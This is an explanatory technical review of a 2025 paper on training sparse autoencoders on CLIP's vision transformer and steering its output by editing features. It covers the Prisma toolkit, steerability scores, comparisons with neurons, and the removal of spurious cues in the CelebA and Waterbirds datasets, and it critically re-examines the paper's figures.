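# Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders

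## Training sparse autoencoders on CLIP with the Prisma toolkit

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is a neural network that scores how well a caption fits an image. Its image half is now a common part of larger systems that handle both pictures and text. CLIP's inner workings are hard to interpret because it represents an image as long lists of numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool from research on language models, to rewrite those lists as sums of more readable parts. They then changed individual parts while the model ran and measured the effect on its output.

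The paper has nine authors, led by Sonia Joseph of Mila and McGill University in Montreal, with others at Fraunhofer HHI in Berlin and at UC Berkeley. They posted it in April 2025 and presented it at a workshop of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in a track outside the published proceedings. The workshop was on mechanistic interpretability for vision, the attempt to explain what an image network does from the computations inside it.

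### How CLIP compares an image with a caption

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector. Training adjusts the two together so that an image $I$ and its own caption $t$ get vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. The measure of agreement is cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|\;\|M_{\text{text}}(t)\|}$$

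This is enough for zero-shot classification, which means classifying pictures without any training on the classes. A user writes one caption per class ("A photo of a tabby cat"), encodes all the captions, and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image. Any list of words can serve as the classes, so the same procedure can also show which words a change inside the model makes more likely. The paper's steering measurements depend on this procedure.

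The image encoder is a vision transformer. The paper uses ViT-B/32, which cuts an image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each 32 pixels wide, and turns every patch into a vector called a spatial token. A fiftieth vector, the CLS token, starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches. The network has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the token's running vector, called its residual stream, which has 768 coordinates. After layer 11, CLIP projects the CLS token into the space shared with the text encoder and ignores the other 49 tokens.

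### What a sparse autoencoder does

A coordinate of the residual stream is rarely a good unit of explanation, because the network seems to represent many more things than it has coordinates. An SAE is a small separate network that looks for better units. Given a vector $x$ from inside the model, it computes

$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,n_j,\qquad \epsilon(x)=x-\hat{x}$$

Here each $n_j$ is a direction of length one, $f_j(x)$ is the strength with which that direction is present in $x$, $b$ is a constant offset, and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ misses. A direction together with its strength is a feature. The dictionary of features is far larger than the vector itself, so there are many ways to write any given $x$, and the training loss favours those that use few features at a time:

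$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_j |f_j(x)|$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, penalizes total activation and pushes most of the $f_j$ to exactly zero. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Researchers measure this tradeoff with L0, the number of features active on one token, and explained variance, the share of the variation in the original vectors that the reconstruction reproduces. The loss does not reward features for being understandable to people, but researchers found, first in language models, that they often are.

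Because the decomposition is a sum, an experimenter can edit one term and leave the rest in place. Setting one $f_j$ to zero, for example, removes the corresponding direction's contribution from the vector passed to the next layer.

### Forerunners and the Prisma library

Several people had trained SAEs on CLIP before. In 2024 Hugo Fry and Gytis Daujotas each extracted interpretable features from its image encoder, and Daujotas used them to alter the pictures an image generator produced. Sukrut Rao and colleagues named SAE features automatically by matching them to CLIP's word vectors. PatchSAE, by Hyesu Lim and colleagues, traced features to particular image patches. Joseph and colleagues added a systematic count of how many features change the output, and tests on practical tasks.

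The project goes back to March 2024, when Joseph (2024) introduced a software library called Prisma in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, a post written in collaboration with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. One of the post's open problems was to find overloaded neurons in a vision transformer and disentangle the layer with SAEs, which is roughly what the 2025 paper does.

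Prisma exists because most interpretability software was built for language models. It was modeled on TransformerLens, a library that lets a researcher record or overwrite any internal vector while a language model runs. Vision transformers have nearly the same architecture, but Joseph pointed out several ways the language methods don't carry over directly. Attention runs in both directions, so there is no "earlier" or "later" token. The prediction comes from the CLS token rather than the last token. Images also lack a fixed vocabulary, so a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". Vision interpretability was also a smaller field, with fewer papers and fewer people to share code.

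By 2025 Prisma offered one interface to more than 75 vision and video transformers, along with over 80 trained SAEs for download. It can also train transcoders, which imitate the computation of an MLP block with sparse features, and crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several layers. The downloadable weights are most useful to groups with little computing power. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* had already released eight SAEs for a larger CLIP model in 2024, each trained on 1.2 billion tokens, but they covered only that model and a handful of its layers.

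The weights are on Hugging Face, where the Prisma-Multimodal account hosts separate SAEs for MLP outputs and the residual stream, as well as the CelebA and Waterbirds versions that the paper used for its tests on faces and birds. In late 2025 the listing showed only 64 and 101 downloads for two of the ViT-B/32 SAEs. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) cites both the toolkit and the steering paper, and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) cites the steering paper. The tooling around Prisma has meanwhile moved towards models that take images and answer in text. *Spectra* (Neo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a library for such models, including Qwen3-VL and LLaVA 1.5.

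### The training recipe

Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. Each SAE expands 768 coordinates into 49,152 features, a factor of 64. The vanilla SAEs use the loss above, with a ReLU that sets negative activations to zero and values of $\lambda$ from $10^{-12}$ to 1. The Top-K SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features on each token, with $k$ set to 64, 128 or 256, so their L0 is fixed in advance.

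The team trained the general-purpose SAEs for one pass through ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs. To fill the dictionary with features that matter for the task, they trained the task-specific SAEs for two passes through either CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, or Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. They enlarged Waterbirds with rotated, cropped, flipped and higher-contrast copies. An extra loss term ("ghost grads") revived features that had stopped activating, a frequent problem in dictionaries of this size.

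ImageNet-1K has about 1.28 million training images. At 50 tokens per image, one pass yields about 64 million vectors, only around a twentieth of the number used to train each SAE in the 2024 suite.

### Spatial tokens that need hundreds of features

These SAEs used surprisingly many features. On spatial tokens, Joseph and colleagues found an L0 (the number of features active per token) of 300 to 700, compared with an average of 20 to 50 for publicly available SAEs for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Patches near the centre of the image had higher counts than those at the edges, through to the last layer, presumably because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. The CLS token was about as sparse as a GPT-2 token in the early layers but became dense around layers 6 and 7.

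*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* takes this as a sign of fundamental differences in how vision and language models process information. That is a strong conclusion to draw from L0, which depends on the penalty the experimenter picks. In the paper's evaluations, two SAEs trained on the MLP output in layer 0 differ tenfold in L0, with one at 57 and 89% of variance explained, and the other at 598 and 99%. A fairer comparison holds explained variance roughly constant, so the table lists, for each of the first six layers, the MLP-output SAE that came closest to 90%.

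| Layer | L1 penalty | Explained variance | L0, all tokens | L0, CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 89% | 57 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 91% | 593 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 90% | 691 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.00005 | 89% | 973 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.00005 | 88% | 985 | 36 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 88% | 930 | 93 |

After the correction, density remains high everywhere in the table except layer 0. It is also high in the residual stream, where a Prisma SAE at layer 2 needs about 718 features to explain 91% of the variance. The Top-K SAEs, which are limited to 64 features per token, explain between 68% and 83% of the variance, depending on the layer.

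A result from April 2026 is harder to reconcile with a general gap between vision and language. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained SAEs on the final layer of three CLIP models with a budget of about 30 features per token, which is within GPT-2's range. On ViT-B/16, these left only 10% of the variance unexplained. That average probably understates the error on ordinary patches, because a few tokens in these models have enormous norms and so account for much of the total variance, and the SAE reconstructs them almost perfectly (2% unexplained) with 13 features each. Even so, the difference between 30 features and several hundred is large.

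Patch size may explain some of this density. ViT-B/16 uses 16-pixel patches, which have a quarter of the area of ViT-B/32's, so each token represents less of the image. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) offered this explanation in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, when they too found ViT-B/16 easier to approximate than ViT-B/32. The missing vocabulary that Joseph described in 2024 could also play a part, since a patch that is yellow, feathered and part of a bird may need a separate feature for each property. The SAE itself may contribute as well, because an L1 penalty shrinks every activation and can leave a long tail of weak features active, and a dictionary of 49,152 directions may need more than one pass through ImageNet to converge. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time on the same model, so the evidence for now supports only the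 narrower claim that SAEs of this kind give dense descriptions of ViT-B/32's spatial tokens.

Other groups have addressed the trade-off directly. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), proposed an SAE that learns features in a hierarchy, so it isn't restricted to one fixed level of sparsity. *Sparse CLIP* builds sparsity into CLIP's training instead of adding a separate SAE.

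### Reconstructions that lower the loss

Prisma's developers found cases where replacing $x$ with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ improved the model, although an imperfect reconstruction should make it slightly worse. At layer 11, the replacement lowered the classification loss from 6.7622 to 6.7578.

Replacing the vectors with zeros gives a loss of 6.9086, about the same as a uniform guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes ($\ln 1000 \approx 6.908$). Unmodified CLIP's loss is only 0.146 lower than chance, which is odd for a model that classifies ImageNet quite well. The loss was probably computed without CLIP's usual scale factor, which multiplies cosine similarities by about 100 before they are turned into probabilities. Without that step, an advantage of 0.15 in cosine similarity for the right class produces almost exactly the loss reported. The improvement of 0.0044 is then about 3% of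 the distance between chance and the original model, but it doesn't show whether more images were classified correctly.

The effect is also not general. All 24 of the MLP-output SAEs that Joseph and colleagues evaluated in layers 0 to 5 raised the loss, which is measured here on a different scale, with the unmodified model at about 3.41. Most raised it slightly, but the worst, in layer 1, raised it to 4.52. For the Top-K SAEs on the residual stream, the reported loss is unchanged to three decimals in all eleven layers listed, and CLIP's output has a similarity of 1.0 with the original. This is hard to believe for layer 2, where the reconstruction discards about a third of the variance. The reconstructions may never have reached the later layers in this evaluation.

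A small gain is still plausible because the part of a vector that an SAE fails to capture may be partly noise, and removing noise can help. Similarly, when Ro and colleagues removed a whole class of features from CLIP, a simple classifier trained on the remainder did slightly better.

### Local and global features

That class consisted of features that respond to an image as a whole. The 2024 list of open problems included the question of why patches in CLIP's upper layers store global information, and Ro and colleagues give a way to find the features responsible. They take the five images that activate a feature most and crop each one twice, shifting the second crop by a single patch. The overlapping patches are identical in both crops except for their position and surroundings. A feature that still activates on the same patches is local, while one whose activation moves elsewhere depends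 on context. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two activation maps, meaning the least work needed to reshape one into the other.

In ViT-B/16, 17,329 features were local and 7,247 were global. The global features activate mainly on the high-norm tokens mentioned above, which tend to appear in plain background and hold little information about their own patch. The summed activation of the global features averaged 83 on those tokens and under 2 on the rest.

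Removing the global features raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.8% to 75.5%. Removing the local ones cut it to 64.9% and more than halved the score on segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. The pattern does not fully hold for the largest model tested, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, where removing the local features raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%. The distinction complicates steering, because Joseph and colleagues set a feature to the same value on every patch at once, and almost no feature, local or global, naturally does that.

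### Replacing the MLP blocks

SAEs describe the vectors at one layer but not the computation that produced them. Chatzoudis and colleagues tried to capture that computation with cross-layer transcoders. The transcoders predict each MLP block's output from sparse features read at that layer and all earlier ones, with 128 active features per token and layer. The predictions explained roughly 85% to 95% of the variance on average. A stricter test is to run CLIP with the predictions in place of the real MLP outputs, so that errors accumulate from layer to layer.

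When all twelve MLPs were replaced for the CLS token alone, ViT-B/32 scored 80.9% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 80.4% for the original model. Applying the replacement to all tokens lowered accuracy to 68.9%. Restricting it to layers 7 to 11 brought accuracy back to 80.4%, so the loss comes from the early processing of patches. ViT-B/16 lost less accuracy under full replacement, dropping from 84.3% to 80.9%.

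A prediction for layer 8 can draw on nine sets of 128 features, or 1,152 in all, so comparisons with SAE density need care. Even so, the spatial tokens of ViT-B/32 were again hard to describe sparsely. The method also shows where each token's content comes from. Most of what an MLP adds to a spatial token comes from features at that same layer. The CLS token draws on features from many layers, including several early ones, which may be why a poor approximation at any single layer does it so little harm.

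## Which features can steer CLIP's output

A feature can respond to something recognizable in images and still have no effect on CLIP's output. To find out which features do affect it, Joseph and colleagues changed thousands of them one at a time and measured how far each change shifted the output towards particular words. They call this score steerability.

### How the score works

The procedure is zero-shot classification with a very broad list of classes. The team took a vocabulary of 5,000 words and encoded each word with CLIP's text encoder. For an image $i$, they compared the image vector with all the word vectors and applied a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to 1. This gives a distribution $P_i$ over the vocabulary. They then picked a feature $f$, set its activation to a strength $s$ on every patch, let the rest of the network run, and recorded the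 new distribution $\tilde P_i$. The score is the squared change, summed over the words $v$ and averaged over the images:

$$S_f=\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}\bigl(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\bigr)^2$$

(The formula as printed in the paper leaves out the sum over words, but the worked example beside it includes one.)

The score squares each word's change in probability, so it is higher when steering concentrates probability on fewer words. If steering moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ words that each had almost none before, the score is $n\times(1/n)^2=1/n$, which is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for two and 0.1 for ten. Joseph and colleagues count a feature as steerable if it scores above 0.10, so a feature that spreads probability evenly has to promote fewer than ten words. Raising a single word's probability by 32 percentage points is also enough, since $0.32^2\approx0.10$,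 even if the remaining probability is scattered across many words.

The score also rises when a word's probability falls. If CLIP gave one word a probability of 1 and steering shifted all of it to another word, both changes would count and the score would be 2. This probably matters little, because with 5,000 words to choose from, CLIP will seldom give any single word a probability close to 1.

A related measure, $\Delta P_f$, averages the change without squaring it to measure how much a given word gained. The team compared whole layers by the mean of $S_f$, by the share of features above the threshold, and by "concept coverage", which is meant to capture the portion of the vocabulary that steering can reach.

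### Dragons, trees and helicopters

Joseph and colleagues scored 12,000 of the 49,152 features in one vanilla SAE at layer 11, the last layer, using a strength of 150. Of these, 1,322 (11%) passed the threshold. About 100 were what they call perfectly steerable, meaning that nearly all the probability went to one word. If the sample is representative, the full dictionary has around 5,400 steerable features. In CLIP's deeper layers, typically 10–15% of features were steerable.

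One of the features with a perfect score steers to "dragon". Two other features, "tree" and "apache", have similar scores but steer differently. The "tree" feature steers precisely to tree words, while the "apache" feature spreads its probability over words connected with helicopters, such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue". $S_f$ can miss this difference because it is 0.25 both when one word has half the probability and the rest is thinly scattered, and when four words have a quarter each.

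Most features steered the output much less. Some hardly changed the distribution, and others spread probability over hundreds or thousands of words. Joseph and colleagues suggest that such a feature may have no meaningful effect on the output, may work only in combination with other features, or may represent something the vocabulary has no word for. Their example of the last is a feature that promotes "sand", "desert", "beach", "ground" and "floor" rather than any single word. It also promotes "rings" and "mouse", so a missing word may not be the whole explanation.

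### What a strength of 150 does

The team chose 150 because larger values made no further difference. At layer 11, this happens because CLIP normalizes the size of the CLS token before the final projection. Once the added direction is much longer than the token itself, it determines almost all of the result, and the image has almost no influence. The score then mostly describes where the feature's direction points among the word vectors. It doesn't measure the feature's effect at the strengths it reaches on real photographs, or predict what happens when someone switches the feature off.

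This may be another reason why many features are weak. CLIP discards the patches after layer 11, so a feature that activates only on patches at that layer normally can't affect the output. Steering adds it to the CLS token, where it may never occur naturally. If the team trained this SAE on all 50 tokens of each image, 49 of every 50 training vectors came from patches, so such features could be common.

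The counts also depend on how sharply the softmax separates the words. Joseph and colleagues describe it as acting on dot products and mention no scale factor. With plain cosine similarities, a perfect match competing with 4,999 unrelated words would get a probability of only about 0.0005, so perfect steering would be impossible. They must have used CLIP's usual multiplier of about 100, or vectors not scaled to length one. With the multiplier, a word whose similarity is 0.05 higher than the next-best word's gets roughly 150 times the probability, so a perfectly steerable feature may give its word only a modest lead in similarity.

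### Do the promoted words belong together?

$S_f$ ignores meaning. A feature that splits its probability between "carrot" and "organization" scores the same as one that splits it between "carrot" and "turnip". To address this, Joseph and colleagues propose a second measure, where $P(v\mid f)$ is the probability that the steered feature gives to a word, $v$ inside the norm is the word's vector, and $\mu$ is the mean of all the word vectors:

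$$D_f=\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}P(v\mid f)\,\lVert v-\mu\rVert_2$$

They report that it correlates with the features that looked coherent by eye, and leave further work for later. Their justification assumes that the word vectors are spread evenly over a sphere of radius one, so that $\mu$ is close to zero. But then every word lies at a distance of about 1 from $\mu$, and $D_f$ is about 1 for every feature. Real CLIP vectors are less evenly spread, so the measure varies, but it tracks how unusual the promoted words are.

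The paper's reasoning would fit a slightly different formula, which averages the word vectors before measuring the distance from $\mu$, $\lVert\sum_v P(v\mid f)\,v-\mu\rVert_2$. Closely related words would then score near 1, while the vectors of $n$ unrelated words with equal weight would partly cancel, giving a score of about $1/\sqrt n$.

### Features against coordinates

One of the paper's main claims is that SAE features give much better control than the model's own units, meaning the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. Individual coordinates can steer as strongly as features, and a similar proportion of them do, but features cover many more words. From a 25% sample of each at layer 11, features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words and coordinates about 50.

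A quarter of the dictionary is far more units than a quarter of the coordinates, however:

| | Units sampled | Words reached | Words per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | about 12,000 | about 550 | 4.6 |
| Residual-stream coordinates | about 190 | about 50 | 26 |

There were 64 times as many features as coordinates, but they reached only 11 times as many words, or just over a sixth as many per unit. Some of that decline is expected, because in a larger sample a new unit is more likely to reach a word that another has already reached. A fairer test would draw 190 features at random. About 21 of them would pass the threshold, and unless each reached two or three new words, they would cover less of the vocabulary than the coordinates did. The tenfold gain is real for someone who wants many individual features to steer with, but it comes from the number of features.

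The paper also leaves unclear what its coverage figures measure. It defines coverage as the number of units that score above a second, higher threshold. But fifty out of 190 coordinates would be 26%, and only 10–15% pass even the lower threshold, so the reported numbers are probably counts of distinct words.

### Coordinates are a weak stand-in for neurons

Joseph and colleagues call the residual stream's coordinates neurons, but the word more often refers to the hidden units inside an MLP block. Each hidden unit passes through its own nonlinear function, which makes it more likely to take on a particular role during training. This applies much less to the residual stream's coordinates. Apart from some details of normalization, one could rotate the stream's axes, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a network that computes the same thing with completely different coordinates.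 There is therefore little reason to expect these coordinates to be easy to interpret, so beating them is a low bar. The paper did not test the MLP hidden units. ViT-B/32 has 3,072 of them in each block, or 36,864 in all, which is not far short of the size of the SAE's dictionary.

Research on language models has made this omission look more important. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAEs do. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which has the same weakness as the residual stream.

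In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that interpretability researchers had misread the evidence for tangled neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an older image classifier, with modern architectural improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count.

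Two posts from November 2026 support part of the argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates a language model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), treats each neuron as a ready-made steering vector, because it always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. These vectors steered language models about as well as trained methods did.

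Studies disagree somewhat about how sparse neurons are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. None of these studies measured steering in CLIP. That experiment would be simple, because a neuron's output vector is a direction, like an SAE feature's, and $S_f$ would apply to it unchanged.

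### Cleaner features, and a model that can describe them

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, separated the effects of sparsity and dictionary size, but they measured how focused each unit's meaning was, not how well it could steer the model. They scored each unit by how similar its activating images were to one another, using a separate vision model to judge similarity and giving more weight to images that activated the unit strongly. To check the score against human judgement, they showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. People agreed with the score in 79% of 1,000 comparisons. Agreement was 56% when the two units' scores were close and 94% when they were far apart.

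On a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the best raw coordinate scored 0.01. The best feature of an SAE with no more units than the layer itself scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. About 90% of the features in one such SAE also scored higher than the raw coordinates. So size can't fully explain the SAEs' advantage, at least when it comes to meaning. However, the score puts raw coordinates at a disadvantage because it rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. A coordinate that takes positive and negative values on nearly every image then gives middling weight to all of them, however consistent its strongest images are.

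The typical score rose as the dictionary grew to four times the layer's width, then fell. In very wide SAEs, it was lower than in the SAE with no expansion, but the number of clean features kept growing. Steerability followed much the same pattern, with wide dictionaries containing many good features among a larger number of poor ones.

Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA, a model that feeds CLIP's patch vectors to a language model and answers questions in text. They trained an SAE on the patch vectors at layer 22, set one feature to 100 on every patch, and asked LLaVA to name the image's content in one word. They measured how well the answer matched the images that most activate the feature. Steering raised the average match score from 0.212 to 0.259 with a blank white image and 1,000 features, and from 0.211 to 0.263 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ten features. A correct class name scores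 0.283, so steering closed about two-thirds of the gap between the unsteered answers and a correct class name.

The change in LLaVA's output is better evidence of control than a shift in word probabilities, because LLaVA's language model was trained separately from the SAE. The change can also be gradual. As the researchers turned up a pencil feature, LLaVA's love poem first took on pencil-like attributes and finally became a poem about pencils.

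### Readable features are not reliably steerable

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method to test whether the features people can understand are the ones that steer the output. The researchers gave each of 65,536 features the best-fitting label from a list of 1,197 visual concepts and scored the fit. They then steered each feature on a white image and scored how well LLaVA's one-word answer matched the label. The table splits the features at the average of each score.

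| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low interpretability** | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| **High interpretability** | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Only 19% of the features are above average on both interpretability and steerability. Because the cut-offs are averages, that percentage is a poor guide to how many features are good enough to use. The two scores are only weakly related, since 17% of the features would be above average on both if the scores were independent. Among the more interpretable features, 49% steer well, compared with 41% of the less interpretable ones. Looking at a feature's top images is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will steer.

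The SAE had no feature for many concepts. It had one for 96% of the concepts on the short visual list, but for only 55% and 73% of those on two larger lists based on ImageNet, and 28% of 20,000 common English words. The SAE was trained on ImageNet, so unfamiliar pictures can't account for the gaps in the two ImageNet lists.

The researchers deleted the worst features, kept 30,000, and trained new ones for the missing concepts, using CLIP's own classifications as labels. Across three models that use image encoders, interpretability rose by an average of 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. In LLaVA, however, the new features scored lower for steerability on a white image (0.219) than the retained ones (0.252). The original SAE averaged 0.203, and the average rose mainly because the weak features were gone. The new features do supply concepts that a user asked for, which deletion alone can't do.

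### Steering without choosing a feature

It is possible to avoid the choice of feature altogether. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, amplify every feature that is active on an image's CLS token, without using labels. In the notation used earlier, where $\hat x$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $b$ its constant offset, the new vector is

$$x+\alpha(\hat x-b)=x+\alpha(x-b)-\alpha\,\epsilon(x)$$

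The method then rescales the result to its original length. The offset is roughly the average image vector, so the method exaggerates whatever makes an image different from the average. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, by 3.5 points with ViT-B/32 and 4.1 with ViT-B/16, and by about one point on a set of 200 bird species.

The equation also shows that the shift depends little on individual features. If the reconstruction is perfect, $\epsilon(x)$ is zero, the features disappear from the equation, and the average vector alone produces the same shift.

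A second experiment chose which features to amplify by comparing similar images that share a class with similar images that don't. When the true labels of those images were used, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 21.4 points. Steering with CLIP's ordinary vectors and the same labels raised it by 20.2, so most of the improvement came from the labels. Sparse features had a larger advantage over ordinary vectors when the labels were only CLIP's guesses and the classes were hard to tell apart. On the bird species, they raised ViT-B/32's accuracy by 1.1 points, while ordinary vectors lowered it by 3.9. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the features needed for an SAE's reconstruction are often not the ones needed for a task, and that the main difficulty is selecting the right ones.

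### Training CLIP to be sparse

In *Sparse CLIP*, a team that included Joseph widened CLIP's final output 72-fold, to 55,296 dimensions, and set negative values to zero. The model was trained on 2.2 billion image–caption pairs and used fewer than 1% of the dimensions at a time. It averaged 75.6% accuracy on six general benchmarks, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP trained the same way, but it was worse at matching images with captions that describe several things. By comparison, passing vectors through one of the Prisma SAEs lowered ViT-B/32's average from 57.5% to 56.6%.

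Images that activate the same feature were also more alike than for the Prisma SAE (0.549 against 0.519, with a baseline of 0.485 for the whole dataset). The two SAEs came from CLIP models of different sizes, so the training method may not explain all of the difference.

Most features respond to text as well as images, which is their main advantage for steering. A user can enter the word "cat", see which features activate, and turn those up, instead of testing thousands of features to find out which words they promote. The researchers connected a slightly sparser version of the model to a language model and tried this on 50,000 ImageNet images, suppressing the features for the correct label and boosting those for a random one. The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the random one. Output broke more often when the researchers steered more strongly or changed more features,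 which they detected by looking for abnormally long answers. They settled on boosting one or two features at a time, at a moderate strength.

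## Removing misleading cues from hair colour and background

Steering can also mean switching a feature off, which Joseph and colleagues did to make CLIP rely less on spurious correlations. These are cues that often accompany the right answer without being the reason for it. For example, if most of the blond people in CLIP's training pictures are women, CLIP can learn to treat blond hair as a sign that someone is a woman and misclassify blond men.

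The team used two datasets. In CelebA, CLIP had to tell men from women, with blond hair as the misleading cue. Most studies that use CelebA, including *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), instead predict blond hair with gender as the cue, so their scores aren't comparable with the team's. In Waterbirds, CLIP had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with the land or water behind the bird as the misleading cue.

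Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of label and cue. Overall accuracy can be high even when the model does badly on one group, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Unmodified CLIP scored 92.78% overall on CelebA but 77.78% on its worst group. On Waterbirds it scored 68.81% overall and 22.43% on the worst group, below the 50% expected from guessing.

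### How the team chose features

Joseph and colleagues split the training images into those with the cue, $D_A$, and those without it, $D_{\bar A}$. For each layer $l$, they selected the SAE features whose average activation was higher on the first set by more than a threshold $\tau$:

$$F^l_\tau=\Bigl\{\,j \;\Big|\; \mathbb E_{x\sim D_A}\bigl[f^l_j(x)\bigr]>\mathbb E_{x\sim D_{\bar A}}\bigl[f^l_j(x)\bigr]+\tau\Bigr\}$$

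Raising the threshold excludes features that are barely related to the cue and keeps only the most strongly related ones. The team tried thresholds from $10^{-6}$ to 1. For each threshold, they set all the selected features to zero (zero ablation), one layer at a time, and measured accuracy on validation images. They then tested the best set of features on held-out images.

The team defined "best" in two ways. Under the strict condition, they sought the highest overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under the relaxed condition, they prioritised the worst group and accepted a drop of up to 4% in the others. As controls, they switched off random features and applied the same rule to the 768 coordinates of the residual stream.

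The rule ignores the label, so it can select features for the bird as well as the background. In the standard Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds are on their usual background, so a feature for ducks activates more on pictures with water and can be selected. Switching it off would make waterbirds harder to recognize. Comparing images within a single class would avoid this. The rule as written also selects features for water but not for land, even though land misleads CLIP about a waterbird in a forest. The paper's example images show features for both, so the team may have applied the rule in both directions.

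### Results on blond hair

The paper doesn't give the group sizes, but you can infer them from the percentages. Every worst-group score for CelebA corresponds to a whole number of images out of 180, the number of blond men in the standard test set. The Waterbirds scores are consistent with a group of 642 images, the number of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set.

| | Best layer | Worst-group accuracy | Correct images |
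|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, unmodified | – | 77.78% | 140 of 180 |
| CelebA, strict | 7 and 8 | 81.11% | 146 of 180 |
| CelebA, relaxed | 9 | 86.67% | 156 of 180 |
| Waterbirds, unmodified | – | 22.43% | 144 of 642 |
| Waterbirds, strict | 2 | 24.61% | 158 of 642 |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 5 | 36.60% | 235 of 642 |

The strict gain on CelebA is therefore six images. The overall accuracy is consistent with a test set of 720 images, so the team probably tested 180 from each of the four groups. If so, blond men made up 40 of CLIP's 52 errors, and CLIP was already about 98% accurate on the other three groups.

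A gain of six images is weak evidence on its own, especially as Joseph and colleagues picked the best of 58 combinations of layer and SAE after testing them all. The full results are more convincing. Under the strict condition, 40 of the 58 combinations raised worst-group accuracy, 18 left it unchanged and none lowered it. At layer 7, each of the five SAEs led to five or six more images being classified correctly. These tests aren't independent, because they use the same 180 men and the gains may come from the same few borderline cases, but they make it unlikely that the improvement was due to a lucky choice of SAE.

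The relaxed condition did better. At layer 9, CLIP classified 16 more blond men correctly and, on net, only two fewer images in the other groups. Overall accuracy rose to 94.72%, higher than under any strict setting, so the loss in accuracy that the relaxed condition allowed was hardly needed. The strict search probably missed this set of features because of noise in the validation scores.

### Results on backgrounds

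The Waterbirds results are less consistent. Of 36 combinations of layer and SAE, five raised worst-group accuracy under the strict condition, two lowered it, and 29 left both scores unchanged, presumably because the search found nothing worth switching off. All five improvements came from vanilla SAEs.

The paper's main table makes the results look slightly better than this because it combines scores from different SAEs in the same row. For layer 2, it lists an overall accuracy of 71.95%, from a Top-K SAE whose worst-group accuracy fell to 21.65%, and a worst-group accuracy of 24.61%, from a vanilla SAE whose overall accuracy was 68.99%. For layer 0, it lists 69.42% overall and 22.43% for the worst group, but the SAE that scored 69.42% had a worst-group accuracy of 20.25%.

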